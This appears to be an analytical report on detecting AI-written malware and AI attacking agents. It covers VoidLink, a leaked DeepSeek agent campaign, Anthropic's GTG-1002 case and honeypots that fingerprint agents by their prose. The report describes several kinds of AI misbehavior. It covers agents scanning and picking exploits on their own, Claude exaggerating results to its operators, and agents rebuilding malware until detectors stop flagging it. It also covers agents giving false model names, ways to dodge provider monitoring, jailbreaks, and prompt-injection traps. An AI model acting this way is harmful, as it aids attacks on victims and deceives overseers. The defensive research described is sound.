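Unit 42 could read all this because it had recovered an archive of the source code. TuxBot infects devices with a compiled program, which doesn't contain the comments. Unit 42 also repaired several broken features with a few prompts to a language model, and thinks the operator probably has a better version already. The source code of that version could have just as many comments, and victims still couldn't see them.

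### VoidLink

Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) was the first public description of VoidLink, a framework that gives attackers long-term control of Linux servers, especially in the cloud. The report, published on 13 January, didn't mention AI. Check Point said the developers were highly skilled in several programming languages. It noticed leftover debugging information, which it took as a sign of unfinished work, and thorough documentation, which it took as a sign that the developers planned to sell VoidLink.

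Check Point then found that the developer had left a folder open on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (20 January 2026) describes source code and detailed plans for three development teams, with schedules of up to 30 weeks. A language model had written the plans, and the teams probably didn't exist. Check Point thinks one person directed TRAE SOLO, a commercial coding agent, which wrote almost all of the code.

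The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025. By 4 December VoidLink was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point describes this as less than a week's work, though the two dates are exactly a week apart. The developer had also given the agent a small existing program to start from. When Check Point gave the same plans to the same coding tool, the tool began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's, which supports Check Point's account of how the developer worked.

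The plans are readable traces and much more informative than comments. But they stayed on the developer's server, and Check Point saw them only because the developer made a mistake.

Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published on 16 January, four days before Check Point revealed the plans, put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80% from the code alone. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) therefore went too far in March when it described the use of AI as "invisible" until that mistake exposed it.

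Sysdig had noticed that debug messages had identical formatting in every module and that the version label "_v3" appeared everywhere. The code also contained the placeholder name "John Doe", and its template responses filled in every possible field. Sysdig was right that AI was involved, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at 70–80%, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

Later analysts found more signs. Downing, in *VoidLink*, examined the finished program for the security company Ontinue and found that it displayed a numbered message for each phase of its startup. There was no phase 7, and two different functions were labelled phase 5. Downing thinks the developer generated the code with separate prompts and hardly checked the result. The analysis came out in February, after Check Point's disclosure had made it much easier to know what to look for.

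Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* draws its evidence from leaked source code for VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from the server's administrators. Some comments in the code explained steps that would be obvious to any experienced programmer. Others compared numbered approaches to a problem, and Elastic thinks these comments look like a model's reasoning.

Sysdig had drawn the opposite conclusion from comments in the same rootkit, taking their technically precise Chinese as evidence of a human expert. Both companies may be partly right, since Elastic also thinks a person tested and directed the work. But the disagreement shows how subjective these judgements can be when analysts don't have the developer's own files.

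Victims of VoidLink could have read some of these comments, because one version of the malware carried the rootkit's source code to compile on the victim's machine. Even a compiled program can therefore contain comments if its author packs source code inside.

### A search for marks finds only those who leave them

The number of files that Arctic Wolf's rules can find each month is a product:

marked files = AI-written malware files × share that carry the marks

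Arctic Wolf counted between 1,441 and 2,454 marked files in each month from March 2025 to January 2026, with no clear trend. That could mean that neither the number of AI-written malware files nor the share with marks changed much, or that one rose while the other fell. For example, suppose malware authors produced 1,800 AI-written files in the first month, all with marks, and 3,600 in the last month, half of them with marks. Arctic Wolf would count 1,800 in both months, even though the share with marks had gone through a full half-life.

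The count could also drop because newer models put fewer emoji in their code, so a count based on one year's rules may reflect how widely that year's models are still used.

The rise at the start of the period is also hard to interpret. The count went from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, and Arctic Wolf connects this with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January. But the data include no months before the release for comparison. Arctic Wolf also doesn't say which day in February its collection began, so that month's count may be incomplete.

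Check Point ended its January report by asking how many other advanced frameworks attackers had built with AI without leaving any evidence. To find out, researchers would have to sample malware without regard to the marks and then check what share of it has them.

For a defender, the simplest version is to take a random sample of all malware each month and record how many files contain explanatory comments. This gives the share of malicious cases with the signal, which is the top half of the likelihood ratio. It doesn't require anyone to know who or what wrote each file. With 400 files and a true share of 60%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points:

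1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

A fall from 60% to 30% would be unmistakable in such a sample, but a fall to 57% could easily be chance. Honeypots are a good source for the sample because they record attacks whether or not the code has comments. Public repositories are less suitable because they contain only what people choose to upload.

That sample still wouldn't show whether AI users had started removing comments. If more attackers adopted AI while some existing users cleaned up their code, the two changes could cancel out. To separate them, researchers would need to identify AI-written files from other evidence, such as a provider's records or a developer's exposed plans, and then count the comments in those files only.

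A sample of exposed projects would overstate how common comments are, because a developer who leaves a folder open to the public is probably also careless about comments. Provider records don't cover attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

*MASCOT-Android* (2026) has a better starting point, a curated collection of source code for Android malware. It ran two AI detectors, GPTZero and GPT-Sniffer, on the code and found traces of a language model in, for example, the 2024 version of a program whose code malware authors had reused over time. But the detectors also depend on features that a model tends to leave in code. If an author edits those out, the file will look human-written and the decline will again be invisible.

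### When honest programmers use the same comments

Honest use of AI can weaken the marks far more than the earlier invented example showed. Suppose a company scans 100,000 scripts, of which one in 1,000 is malicious, and comments are as common as in that example: 60% of malicious scripts and 2% of harmless ones. The harmless share then rises to 40%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts with comments | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
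| Harmless scripts with comments | 1,998 of 99,900 | 39,960 of 99,900 |
| Chance that a commented script is malicious | 60 / 2,058 ≈ 2.9% | 60 / 40,020 ≈ 0.15% |

An analyst who checked every commented script would at first look at about 34 scripts for each malicious one, and afterwards at 667. Checking scripts at random would take about 1,000, since 0.1% of all scripts are malicious, so the comments would hardly help any more.

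The 40% is deliberately high, though coding agents had already left their mark on nearly 18% of the pull requests in Amplifying's December sample.

The same comments are much better evidence in a malware repository. If half the files there were malicious, a commented script would have a 97% chance of being malicious in the first case and 60% in the second. Rules that work well for Arctic Wolf's researchers could therefore produce mostly false alarms on a software company's servers.

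A stated criminal aim, like the one in JADEPUFFER's comment about which databases to drop, should remain a more reliable signal. Suppose such statements appear in 10 of the 100 malicious scripts and 10 of the 99,900 harmless ones, perhaps because security testers wrote those. A script with such a statement would then have a 50% chance of being malicious, and still 33% if the number in harmless scripts doubled. But a search for these statements would miss 90 of the 100 malicious scripts.

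Stated aims can also be misleading. TuxBot and the React2Shell script both contain disclaimers describing a harmless aim, though attackers used or built the code for attacks. A search for such disclaimers would also flag a lot of honest teaching material. Attackers can also write comments aimed at scanners. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reported that at least one malware developer had planted text meant to deter AI scanners.

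### How much of it reaches victims

A repository contains what people have written and uploaded, which may differ greatly from what attackers use. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) checked 405 uploaded samples and found that only 12 (3%) had appeared on computers belonging to customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. A separate check of files forwarded by the company's security products found about 15 to 20.

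Unit 42 concludes that the other 97% never reached a real target. It describes them as researchers' demonstrations, files that security teams used to test their defenses, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some of the demonstrations could hardly have been meant for real attacks. In some, for example, nobody could have recovered money sent to the ransom address.

The 3% figure probably underestimates how much AI malware attackers have used. The report came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so Unit 42's check would have missed any sample first used after that. The records also leave out organizations that don't use the company's products.

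The figure may be too high in another way, because Unit 42 counted any malware connected to AI, even if only by a file name. The sample that reached the most victims was a fake recipe application, which appeared at more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 lists it as an AI-themed program but doesn't say a model wrote it.

Eight of the 12 samples in Unit 42's list belong to FunkSec (the count is seven in the report's text), a ransomware family that several researchers believe a model helped to write. FunkSec's developers left debug paths in the programs, containing project names such as "Funksec" and "Darkfunk". So at least some malware authors who used AI were still making the mistake that Miller surveyed in 2019.

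All 12 samples set off alerts, and Unit 42 says that existing methods caught them without any special technique for AI-written code. Palo Alto Networks sells those methods, and its records cover what its products detected better than what they missed. Still, the result fits Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, in which malware from its collection was also detectable by its behavior, such as stealing saved passwords or setting itself to restart.

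Unit 42's description of research code may also lead analysts to mistake some real attacks for research. It mentions verbose debug messages that "no operational threat actor would leave enabled", but Downing found such messages in VoidLink's finished program, and Elastic found signs that its developer had used the rootkit on real targets. If analysts dismiss heavily documented malware in this way, they will leave out some of the attackers who explain themselves most, and readable traces will seem rarer in real attacks than they are.

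## The DeepSeek hacking campaign: an attacker's reasoning read through a leak

In one 2026 hacking campaign, researchers could read step by step why the attacker picked its targets, because the attacker's AI agent had accidentally put its own session logs on the open internet. Comments in malware seldom show this. The owners of the servers the agent probed saw none of its reasoning. The company that ran the model could have read it, but attackers can prevent that without hiding the reasoning, by running a model on their own computers. In late 2026 that meant using a model a few months behind the best, which is only a small disadvantage for many attacks.

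### What the agent did alone

The operator sent DeepSeek a task over Telegram, and the Hermes Agent harness let the model carry it out. Unit 42 recovered one such session, from 7 May 2026. It found no operator instructions after the initial task, so the agent appears to have made the later choices itself.

The agent started with Langflow, the same tool JADEPUFFER got in through. It downloaded a public exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), listed 84 Langflow servers and found one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the server didn't have the settings the exploit needed.

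The agent then checked how widely ten families of products were used and searched GitHub for recent exploits. It settled on n8n, a tool for automating routine work. A search engine for internet-connected systems listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. But the exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent had found none by the end of the recovered log, even after scanning more than 50 other servers.

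The agent didn't break into anything by itself. The operator carried out the successful attacks by hand, taking data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network device, and running commands on 11 servers with marimo notebooks.

Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the agent's attempts and the manual ones, but didn't give separate figures for each. The true number may be higher, because the operator had deleted a file listing the targets of another batch of attacks.

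Some other accounts overstate what the agent did. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) links the "AI-driven attacks" to data theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* says the agent moved on to all seven of the campaign's vulnerabilities. The confusion probably comes from Unit 42's own summary, which says much the same, but Unit 42's detailed list attributes only the attempts on Langflow and n8n to the agent.

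The manual attacks may still have involved AI. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, full access to the folders where they developed exploits. Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful attacks, but it didn't have the Codex conversations, so it couldn't tell whether the tool had helped.

### What the logs revealed

The agent exposed the operator's home directory, including the logs, while responding to a Telegram command. Unit 42 could then read the agent's reasons for its main decisions in the logs. The last column of this table is inferred from the agent's actions, since the servers' own records aren't public.

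| Decision | Reason in the log | What a target could see |
|---|---|---|
| Give up on Langflow | Few servers, "exploitable probably 0" | A scan or a failed attack |
| Choose n8n | A popular exploit for a flaw with the top severity score | Nothing |
| Reject a vulnerable n8n server | Its forms required a login | A few requests for pages, then nothing more |

The agent's choice of n8n is the most useful part of the leak for defenders. The agent noticed that 258 GitHub users had starred the exploit, took this as a sign that attackers were using it widely, and called it "extremely promising". Stars are weak evidence of wide use by attackers, because people also star code they only want to read. But if other agents reason the same way, a public exploit may attract attacks partly because it is popular.

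The log also shows that the login requirement on the rejected n8n server stopped an attack on software that was otherwise vulnerable. The owner might have thought that the visitor had lost interest.

Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. That seems exaggerated for the recovered session, in which the agent checked the versions of about 40 servers. An ordinary script can also do that quickly, but it couldn't easily have chosen another product after the first attack failed, as the agent did.

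The operator's motives are unclear even from these logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told Cybersecurity Dive that the company didn't know whether the targeting was deliberate or whether the servers just ran software that interested the attacker. The most deliberate attack, on a government body in Malaysia, took place over several days. A person did that work by hand, so there is no written reasoning for it. The logs are therefore much more useful for understanding the failed attacks than the successful ones.

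It's also unclear whether the quoted lines come from DeepSeek's chain of thought or from notes it wrote between commands. The agent probably needed to write some of this text to keep track of what had failed, but its enthusiasm about n8n looks habitual.

### What a provider can see

An AI provider doesn't need a leak to see how attackers use its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025, in which a group used the coding agent Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

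The company could see from its own records how the attackers divided the work. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

Anthropic could also see Claude mislead its operators. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work. A victim might have noticed the failed logins, but couldn't have known that Claude had reported the passwords as working.

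But Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection, and doesn't say that it caught the group by reading Claude's reasoning. Its evidence that the AI worked largely alone is the attack's pace, which peaked at thousands of requests, several per second. Clark also relied heavily on speed in the JADEPUFFER case. Anthropic's report doesn't include any of Claude's reasoning, so outsiders can't judge how much it would have revealed.

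The reasoning may not have revealed much, because the attackers falsely told the model that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The model's chain of thought could therefore describe an authorized test in good faith, and a monitor that read only one task might find nothing wrong. But the provider can compare many tasks and accounts.

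Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organizations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Claude had also kept organized notes on the systems it found, the passwords it stole and the progress of each attack. The notes let the group resume after interruptions and pass work from one operator to another. The attackers would have lost this continuity by deleting them, so a long campaign almost has to leave this kind of trace. But the attacks didn't require any of the notes to reach a victim.

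Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. We can't tell from that number how much misuse Anthropic missed, and the company has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. It also sees only what attackers do with Claude.

A later case suggests that attackers may start to remove detection signals automatically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When the products flagged it, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Victims would have seen only a new version, but Anthropic could see that the agents had made it in response to detection.

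This weakens one reason for expecting payload narration to last. Malware authors have often kept a telltale feature because they didn't know it gave them away. An agent that keeps changing the code until the alarms stop can remove such a feature without identifying it as the cause. If security products began blocking code because of its comments, the comments could disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

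### Avoiding the reader

The operator in the DeepSeek campaign also tried Western models but seems to have used them much less than DeepSeek. The saved history for Claude Code had only ten entries, all routine, such as connection tests and a request to install software. The operator had set up Codex to use GPT-5.4. Unit 42 thinks controls like OpenAI's refusals probably led the operator to choose a more permissive model, but the Claude Code history contains no attack requests that Anthropic's model could have refused.

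The operator connected to both Western tools through another company's proxy service. This made the connections harder to trace, but the tools' providers still received the requests.

Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so their activity appears under the customer's name. Anthropic found one hacktivist who had run a campaign on stolen keys for a month, and criminals who had used a single stolen key for about three weeks. The provider could still monitor and read these attackers' conversations. Apparently they wanted Claude enough to accept that risk, or didn't think about it.

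DeepSeek publishes the files of some of its models, but this operator used the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could have read the session. Unit 42 doesn't say whether DeepSeek noticed the attacks or did anything about them. The operator apparently needed only a provider that didn't interfere.

An attacker who does worry about the provider can switch to an open-weight model on a private computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can also remove such a model's safeguards, and that the developer can't ban those users or take the model back.

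The effect on providers is easy to calculate:

share of attacks a provider can read = share on monitored services × share of those with readable reasoning

Suppose that 80% of AI-driven attacks use monitored services and 90% of those have readable reasoning. Providers can then read the reasoning in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all attacks. If half of the attackers on monitored services move to private models, that share halves to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, even though the models still write out their reasoning as openly as before.

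Victims lose nothing directly from such a move, because comments in a payload reach them wherever the model runs. The new model may write more or fewer comments than the old one, but victims can't tell why the comments changed unless they can identify the model from outside.

### What a private model costs

On the forums that Check Point Research followed in January and February 2026, criminals who tried running their own models were often disappointed. They estimated that it would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months of training, and they complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models remained more practical, and VoidLink's developer also used a commercial coding agent.

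That evidence comes mostly from less capable attackers, since Check Point says skilled ones leave far fewer traces on forums. It was also already somewhat dated, because some forum users had installed models from 2023, such as WizardLM and OpenHermes 2.5.

Newer open-weight models are much better at hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. It started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

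GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer. Weak safeguards matter less when attackers run the model themselves, because they could remove stronger ones too.

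Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared overall benchmark scores:

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
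| Barry | October | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Overall scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Overall scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap changed between July and December. But AISI's own earlier tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by AISI's measure the gap had narrowed.

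A gap of this size delays attackers more than it stops them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking index, while GPT-5.4, the model in the DeepSeek operator's Codex setup, scored 157. By October, the operator could have downloaded a model about as good at hacking as the Western one they had tried, and OpenAI could not have refused the requests or disabled the account. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

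The GTG-1002 case is similar. In AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the group. So within about nine months of that detection, a group like GTG-1002 could probably have run a comparable campaign on an open-weight model it ran privately. But AISI's networks had no active defenders, and real networks may be harder to attack.

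Price can also keep attackers on a provider's service, because running a large model privately means finding the hardware. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro completed fewer steps. Those are the developers' prices for online use, so attackers who pay them still leave their conversations with a company.

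Moving to a model several months behind the best hurts attackers most when their targets are too hard for it. Attackers who rely on old flaws and default passwords give up much less. Providers may therefore stop seeing many routine attacks while they can still read the reasoning behind some of the most ambitious ones.

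## Honeypots that get attacking agents to write

Instead of waiting for attackers to leave comments, defenders can build a honeypot that gives an agent what it is looking for only after it has written something, and then study the text. In a November 2026 test with six models, writing style alone correctly identified the model in 77% of simulated attacks in which the agent had been told to give a false name. If comments disappear from attack code, identifying the model could also help defenders tell whether attackers have switched models or started removing the comments.

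### What became of hidden instructions

The first honeypot for AI attackers used a different technique, prompt injection, which tries to slip someone else's instructions into what a model reads. In 2024 the research group Palisade Research put decoy servers online that attackers could enter through SSH, a standard way to type commands on a remote computer. Reworr and Volkov (2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) hid instructions to language models in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One hidden text described a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president.

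As with the text Sysdig planted for JADEPUFFER, a sensible response pointed to a language model or a person. To rule out people, Reworr and Volkov measured response time. Their test agents, running GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read and type. Response time alone could not identify language models, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. At least one of the eight was doubtful. It often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think a person was probably typing. But the count left out any agent that ignored the hidden text. The speed test would also misclassify some newer agents, such as JADEPUFFER's, which took 12 seconds to respond to a failed login and would have looked human by Palisade's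 threshold.

Models have since become much better at noticing hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a decoy server containing a published injection of the type Palisade had used. The injection told the agent to report which model it was. Five models attacked the server in 30 runs, and none gave its name.

The injection also exposed the honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning in 21 of these runs, excluding runs in which the agent had seen the word "trap" in the laboratory's name for the machine. In all 21, the agent called the text a prompt injection while it was still attacking, and in 12 it later called the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, and one recommended warning other agents.

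Hidden instructions can still be useful, though. The agents sent 27 messages to the address in the injection, most likely out of curiosity or as a probe. The messages were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name that the injection had supplied. Palisade needed only a response to suspect that an attacker was a model, so the old method might still have shown that these attackers were AIs, though not which ones. In the attack of 29 May, a real agent followed an instruction that Sysdig had hidden in an error message.

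Another kind of hidden text works even if the model doesn't obey it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short passages on sensitive topics that trigger the safety filters of a model or its provider, which stops the agent. In 152 test attacks with five models, the share that gained full control of a cloud account fell from 57% to 5%. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also hasn't tested models with their safeguards removed. The method yields little text to study because it ends the conversation.

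### A decoy with paperwork

Pasquini and colleagues took a different approach, in which the agent has to write in order to get what it came for. Their title refers to a biblical story about people who gave themselves away by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth". One of their traps imitates a server that holds access keys and database passwords for electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, and works as follows:

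1. The agent finds the server and tries to open a session. The server requires the name of the model the agent runs on. It rejects badly formed names, placeholders and the names of retired models that agents often borrow.
2. The agent asks for the keys to one substation.
3. The server asks for three pieces of writing, one at a time: an entry for the operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It rejects very short texts and exact repeats.
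4. When it has accepted the last text, the server releases the keys.

Many companies require similar records before a change to an important system, so the request looks like normal procedure. It contains no instruction addressed to an AI. The same five models that had refused to name themselves in response to the injection gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs with the trap.

The paperwork takes an attacker very little time or effort. In one run with an earlier version of the trap, the model Kimi K3 wrote five texts and had its first set of keys after 62 seconds. For the next substation, it began resending the same texts with the name changed, so the later texts gave the defender hardly any new evidence.

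### Comparing names and writing style

Agents often tried several names before the server let them in. In one session, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, all of which the server rejected, and then its own. Pasquini and colleagues therefore identify an agent by the first name it gives that has the right form and isn't on their list of commonly borrowed names. Across three traps, the agent declared its true name at some point in 89% of the runs, and this rule selected it in nearly all of those. Simply using the first name given would have been right in only 76%.

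If no declared name passes the check, a program compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It breaks each word into fragments of two to five characters, so that "rollback" contains "roll", "llb" and "back", among others. It counts the fragments and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts. The average over everything the agent wrote is a long list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a similar list, Tₘ, from a few earlier attacks. The program subtracts the average list for all models, μ, from both and measures whether the remaining differences point the same way:

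similarity = cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

The result is 1 if the two lists differ from the average in exactly the same direction and −1 if they differ in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that only two fragments matter. After subtraction, the attacker's list is (0.3, −0.1), model A's is (0.2, −0.1) and model B's is (−0.2, 0.3). The similarity is about 0.99 for A and −0.79 for B, so the program chooses A.

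The main test used 15 models and seven kinds of attack, such as copying data or getting in unnoticed. Fourteen of the models ran in three popular harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the right model, including a second trap built on A2A, a protocol that agents use to talk to one another:

| Trap | Declared name only | Writing style only | Both |
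|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A service | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | No prose to compare | No prose to compare |

Combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the program had no samples from the attacker's harness or type of task. But most of that accuracy came from agents giving their real names. Using style alone, the program identified the right model about half the time, compared with 7% for random guessing among 15 models.

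Some models were also much easier to recognize than others. Style alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of its runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. GLM-5.3 may have been harder to recognize because the test also included the closely related GLM-5.3-Flash.

A separate trap identified the harness without asking the agent for anything. It leaked three credentials in a log. Some harnesses hide certain credentials before the model can read them, so the one the agent used next narrowed down which harness it was running in. The trap also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds, because harnesses time out at different points. Using rules they had written in advance from the harnesses' source code, Pasquini and colleagues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

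That figure combines strong and weak evidence. In 44% of runs a clear reading settled the answer, and in another 47% the rules relied on weaker signs that the model could have produced itself. Claude Opus 5 was also the only model tested in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the model from Claude Code.

Harness marks aren't readable traces, and an operator may not know they exist. Other researchers have found similar marks in agents' behavior. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a website can tell which of 14 models is driving a browsing agent from its actions and timing. A system called Trace identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent typed on a honeypot. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that its developers tested only one model from each of seven families, in a single scenario.

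### When the agent lies about its name

Pasquini and colleagues then tested what happens when an operator wants to hide which model an agent runs on. They used the A2A trap on six models. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and the other five ran in Hermes Agent: Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each was told to gain access to the server. In some runs, the agent also had standing instructions never to reveal its identity and to give a particular false name whenever asked. The researchers tested each model with three false names, all belonging to real models outside the test.

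The agents mostly complied, giving the false name in 92% of these runs and their own in 8%. The share of runs in which each method identified the right model was:

| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Both, accepting any plausible name | 100% | 8% |
| Both, accepting only names of models with stored samples | 100% | 79% |

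One instruction reduced the accuracy of the declared name by about 92% and the accuracy of style by about 5%, from 81% to 77%. With only six models, the smaller drop could be chance. These results are much better evidence than the comparison of JADEPUFFER's two attacks, because the same models did the same task with and without the instruction.

The third row shows the risk of trusting a false name. The original program used writing style only when it had no plausible name, so a plausible lie made it ignore the better evidence. In the last row, the program accepts a name only if it has writing samples for that model. This worked because all three false names belonged to models without samples. The program would still accept a false name if it belonged to another model in the collection, so a defender who expects lies may do better to rely on style alone.

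The 77% is probably optimistic for real attacks. In the main test, style identified these six models in an average of 53% of runs across all the traps. The concealment test was easier in some ways because each model used one harness and had one task, and the program already had samples of all of them attacking the same trap. The comparison between truthful and lying agents is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

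No one told the agents to change how they write, either. The test shows that style persists despite an attempt to hide the name, but it leaves open whether agents could disguise their style if told to.

A test of an earlier tool gives some reason for caution. LLMmap, which Pasquini also helped to develop, identifies a model by asking it questions and comparing the answers. In *From Lab to Wild*, Siposova (2026) tried it on 13 older models inside three applications. Siposova works for Lasso Security, which tests and protects AI applications. LLMmap named the exact model in 62% of cases without an application, 51% inside an ordinary agent and only 18% under a much more restrictive setup. The drop to 51% could be chance, but the drop to 18% was too large for that. The result may not apply to the traps, because LLMmap relies on direct answers and the restrictive setup told the model not to identify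 itself, but it shows that changes around a model can make its style much harder to recognize.

### What the defender can make necessary

In the terms used for payloads, a declared name is a habitual trace, because an agent can lie about it and still get the keys. The prose is a required trace, though here the defender created the requirement. An attacker can leave comments out of a payload, but it has to write the trap's texts to get the keys.

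The agent has to write something, but it can choose what to say. In these tests it was pretending to be an engineer, so what it wrote was mostly false. In one log entry, Kimi K3 wrote that the control room had been told about the planned work, which was part of the cover story. This paperwork only helps to identify the model and doesn't explain an attacker's choice, as a comment like JADEPUFFER's about "High-ROI databases" can. The missing explanation matters less on a honeypot, where the defender already has good reason to suspect an attack.

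Some companies that sell decoys also want them to get attacking agents to reveal their intentions. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy service that greets agents on a company's network and offers to help them with their goals. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) includes a lure meant to persuade an agent to disclose its access and aims. Tracebit's main results measure how much the lures slowed or stopped attacks, so they don't show how often agents told the truth about their aims.

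Identifying the attacker's model could help a defender choose which passage to use, because different passages stopped different models in Tracebit's July tests. That would also give operators a reason to hide which model they use. They have little to gain from hiding it now, because few defenders act on a model's name.

The method depends on a collection of known models. Adding one takes only a few recorded attacks and no retraining, but somebody has to run those attacks each time a developer releases a model. Developers' safeguards can block these runs. Pasquini and colleagues couldn't test many of the most capable commercial models because the models refused the attack tasks, and the team needed special access to include Claude Opus 5.

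If the collection has no writing samples from a model, the program can identify that model only by the name it gives. In a small trial on the open internet, the traps identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, although the original tests included neither. The program had no sample of that model's writing, so the agent presumably gave its name. A new model that gave a false name would avoid identification, or the program would mistake it for the known model with the most similar writing.

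Almost all the other evidence comes from simulated attacks, in which the agent was told to attack the machine that held the trap. Real agents choose among many targets and may never start the writing that the trap requires.

Attackers can also read about the traps, since Pasquini and colleagues published the code. The researchers expect any deception to lose value as it becomes public, so they use an automated process to improve the traps. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap, other agents attack it, and another agent revises it after asking the attackers whether they suspected anything. Like retraining Hotmail's spam filter, this could keep the method working after individual traps stop working, as long as defenders keep paying for new simulated attacks.

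### Agents that recognize a trap

An attacker could avoid all of this by staying away from honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite Rouxii, a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, but in only 19% without them. Other researchers have built agents that skip machines they suspect are decoys.

Recognizing a trap doesn't always lead a model to avoid it. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, gave 21 models 174 snapshots of the kind an attacker collects early on, such as file listings and web server responses. Some lines contained real weaknesses, some contained planted bait and others were harmless. The models marked the lines they would attack and those they thought were traps, producing 10,962 decisions. The comparison group was 47 people from an earlier study who test security by attacking systems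 with permission.

The models took the bait 78.5% of the time, and the people did 37% of the time. When a model mentioned a possible trap in its reasoning, it still attacked one 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Models that voiced suspicion more often weren't noticeably better at avoiding traps. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but they took the bait at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

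The 73% figure may overstate how often models attack something they have just identified as a trap, since it could include many cases where a model suspected one trap but attacked another. In one of the published examples, Kimi K2.5 suspected lines 11 and 12 of being traps and attacked line 10, which was also a trap.

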